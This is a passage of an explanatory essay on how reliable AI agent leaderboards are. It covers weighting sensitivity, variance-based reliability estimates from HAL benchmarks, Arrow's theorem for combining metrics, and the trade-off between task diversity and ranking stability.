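Suppose an agent leads by 10 points on coding, which makes up 60% of a benchmark, and trails by 10 points on research, which makes up the other 40%. Its overall lead is 6 − 4 = 2 points. Moving 10 percentage points of weight from coding to research makes the weights equal and the agents tie. The radius is 0.2 because it counts both the 0.1 taken from coding and the 0.1 added to research. If the agent led on both kinds of task, no weighting could erase its lead, and the radius would be infinite.

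A small radius matters most to users whose work differs from the benchmark. In this example, someone who does equal amounts of coding and research has no reason to prefer the leader.

### When more tasks don't help

Hardy, Azam and colleagues found in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (October 2026) that adding tasks sometimes does almost nothing to fix an order that fails the resampling check. They analysed about 30,000 runs from HAL's nine benchmarks and a smaller set from another collection.

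They define reliability as the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. For models tested on one benchmark, it is

σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_IM/n_i + σ²_MA/n_a + σ²_e/(n_i · n_a))

Here σ²_M is the variance due to lasting differences between models, σ²_IM is the variance from models suiting different tasks, σ²_MA is the variance from models suiting different scaffolds, and σ²_e is the remaining variance. The benchmark has n_i tasks and n_a scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks every noise term except σ²_MA/n_a. If σ²_M is 1, σ²_MA is 2 and there are two scaffolds, reliability can't exceed 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5, even with infinitely many tasks.

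HAL's benchmarks have only two or three scaffolds each, and their reliability for ranking models ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. Even infinitely many similar tasks would raise reliability by less than 0.10 on each benchmark. For Online-Mind2Web, a web benchmark that already has 300 tasks, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

Reliability was 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking complete agents instead of models. Reliability describes the whole field, so a board with both very weak and very strong agents can have a reliable order overall even when neighbours are impossible to separate, as with the ties at the top of SWE-bench Verified. More tasks do help with complete agents, because the scaffold is then part of what the board ranks.

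Testing models on several kinds of benchmark improved the reliability of a general model ranking more than adding tasks to one benchmark. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading the same total number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. About 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144, compared with over $47,000 for the full set.

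These estimates are uncertain because two or three scaffolds are too few to generalize from. For Online-Mind2Web, the estimated agreement between rankings from two different scaffolds is 0.151, but the 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.577. The data also include τ-bench's airline tasks, where HAL recorded many ungraded conversations as failures. If Hardy and colleagues used those scores uncorrected, part of the scaffold effect on that benchmark comes from grading errors.

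### Arrow's theorem

Better data can't remove every inconsistency, because some come from the rule that combines the columns. Gordienko and colleagues give an example from HELM MMLU's formal logic questions, where lower is better for time and length:

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Answer length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

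If each column counts as one vote, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. These results form a cycle, so the votes don't produce a ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same problem for elections in 1785. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects, but they searched many combinations of measures, so cycles would be less common with any one combination.

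In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem isn't limited to majority votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions for combining several rankings into one. Applied to a leaderboard, they are:

- The rule works whatever the rankings in the columns are.
- It always produces an order, possibly with ties but never a circle.
- If every column ranks one agent above another, so does the final order.
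- No single column always decides.
- The order of two agents depends only on how the columns rank those two.

No rule that uses only the rankings can meet all five conditions when there are three or more agents and at least two columns. Majority voting can rank agents in a circle. Averaging the ranks avoids this but violates the last condition, which is why Llama 2 could change the order of Claude and GPT-3.5.

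The theorem doesn't cover rules that use the sizes of the differences. GPT-4 is 25 points more accurate than GPT-3.5 and 0.08 seconds slower, but a majority vote counts each difference as one vote. A weighted sum with fixed bounds uses the sizes. It never produces a circle, and the order of two agents doesn't depend on any third. Min-max scaling also uses the sizes, but a third agent can change the order of the other two, as the swap of A and B showed.

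To use the numbers, someone has to decide how much accuracy a second is worth. Arrow thought it made no sense to add up different people's satisfaction, since nothing shows how much of one person's satisfaction equals a given amount of another's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the economist Amartya Sen replied that a planner may be justified in using such comparisons when they are available. The case for using them seems stronger on a leaderboard, since a company can base its exchange rate between time and accuracy on what a failed task costs. But another company will have a different rate, so the order can still fail the check on weights.

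*Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) discusses the alternative of leaving some pairs unranked when measures have no common scale. The Pareto frontier does this but often leaves a buyer with several agents to choose from.

Majority voting can also work if the measures' rankings follow a pattern. For example, the models might line up from small and fast to large and accurate, with each measure ranking one point on the line highest and models lower the further they are from it. With an odd number of such measures and no ties, majority voting always produces a consistent order. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures, and the pattern held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of them. A leaderboard's developers can test for the pattern before they choose a rule.

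### Diversity against stability

A benchmark with several kinds of task faces the same problem, with tasks in place of columns. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, show how this affects boards that rank models by their share of wins against the others. In their example, three models compete on nine tasks:

| Tasks | Order of the three models | Order after a fourth joins |
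|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

Models 1 and 2 start with 10 wins each. Model 4 loses to model 2 on every task but beats model 1 on three. Model 2 therefore gains nine wins and model 1 only six, which breaks the tie by 19 to 16. (Zhang and Hardt print 17 for model 1, a slip that doesn't affect their conclusion.)

They then measured two properties of 18 real benchmarks, which mostly tested language and image models. Diversity is how much the order of the models differs from task to task. Sensitivity is how much the final order can shift after changes that shouldn't matter. For boards that count wins, they added weaker models. For boards that average scores, they replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones, which brings the models' scores on that task closer together but keeps their order.

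The more diverse benchmarks were generally more sensitive. In the worst case Zhang and Hardt found for the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose six tasks produce very different model rankings, 54% of all pairs among the top 100 models changed places. On SuperGLUE, where the tasks produce mostly similar rankings, 12% did.

The result for averaged scores is less alarming than it sounds, because it allows very large changes in the tasks' weights. Adding random answers to a task shrinks all the gaps between models' scores on it in the same proportion, which affects the order in the same way as giving the task less weight. Zhang and Hardt let a task's weight fall to 1% of its original value or lower, and many people would consider that a different benchmark. When no weight could fall by more than half, 13% of model pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard changed order in the worst case, which is still a lot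 for anyone comparing closely ranked models.

Hardy and colleagues recommend diverse benchmarks because they make rankings more reliable. The apparent conflict with Zhang and Hardt arises because the two studies measure different things. Hardy and colleagues estimate how well a ranking would hold up on similar benchmarks, which improves when a benchmark covers more kinds of task. Zhang and Hardt look for the change that does the most damage to a ranking, which is easier to find when different tasks produce different rankings. A developer can include diverse tasks and publish the results for each kind, so that users can apply their own weights. *BenchBench* (2024), a free software package from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calculates both diversity and sensitivity.

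### A stable ranking of random numbers

Zhang and Hardt created a perfectly stable benchmark for comparison. They gave 100 imaginary models random scores on a single task and copied that task 100 times. Every copy has the same scores, so reweighting the tasks can't change the models' order.

The same benchmark would pass all eight checks, even though its ranking contains no information about what any model can do. Its averages are correct, every model has a result on every task, and a model that scores higher on one copy scores higher on all of them. Removing a model doesn't affect the rest, and every resample gives the same order.

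A real leaderboard can have a milder form of this fault. Its scores may add up and its order may be stable even if its tests accept wrong patches or its users approve reports with invented figures. Finding such errors requires evidence from outside the leaderboard, such as the reviews METR collected from the software's maintainers.
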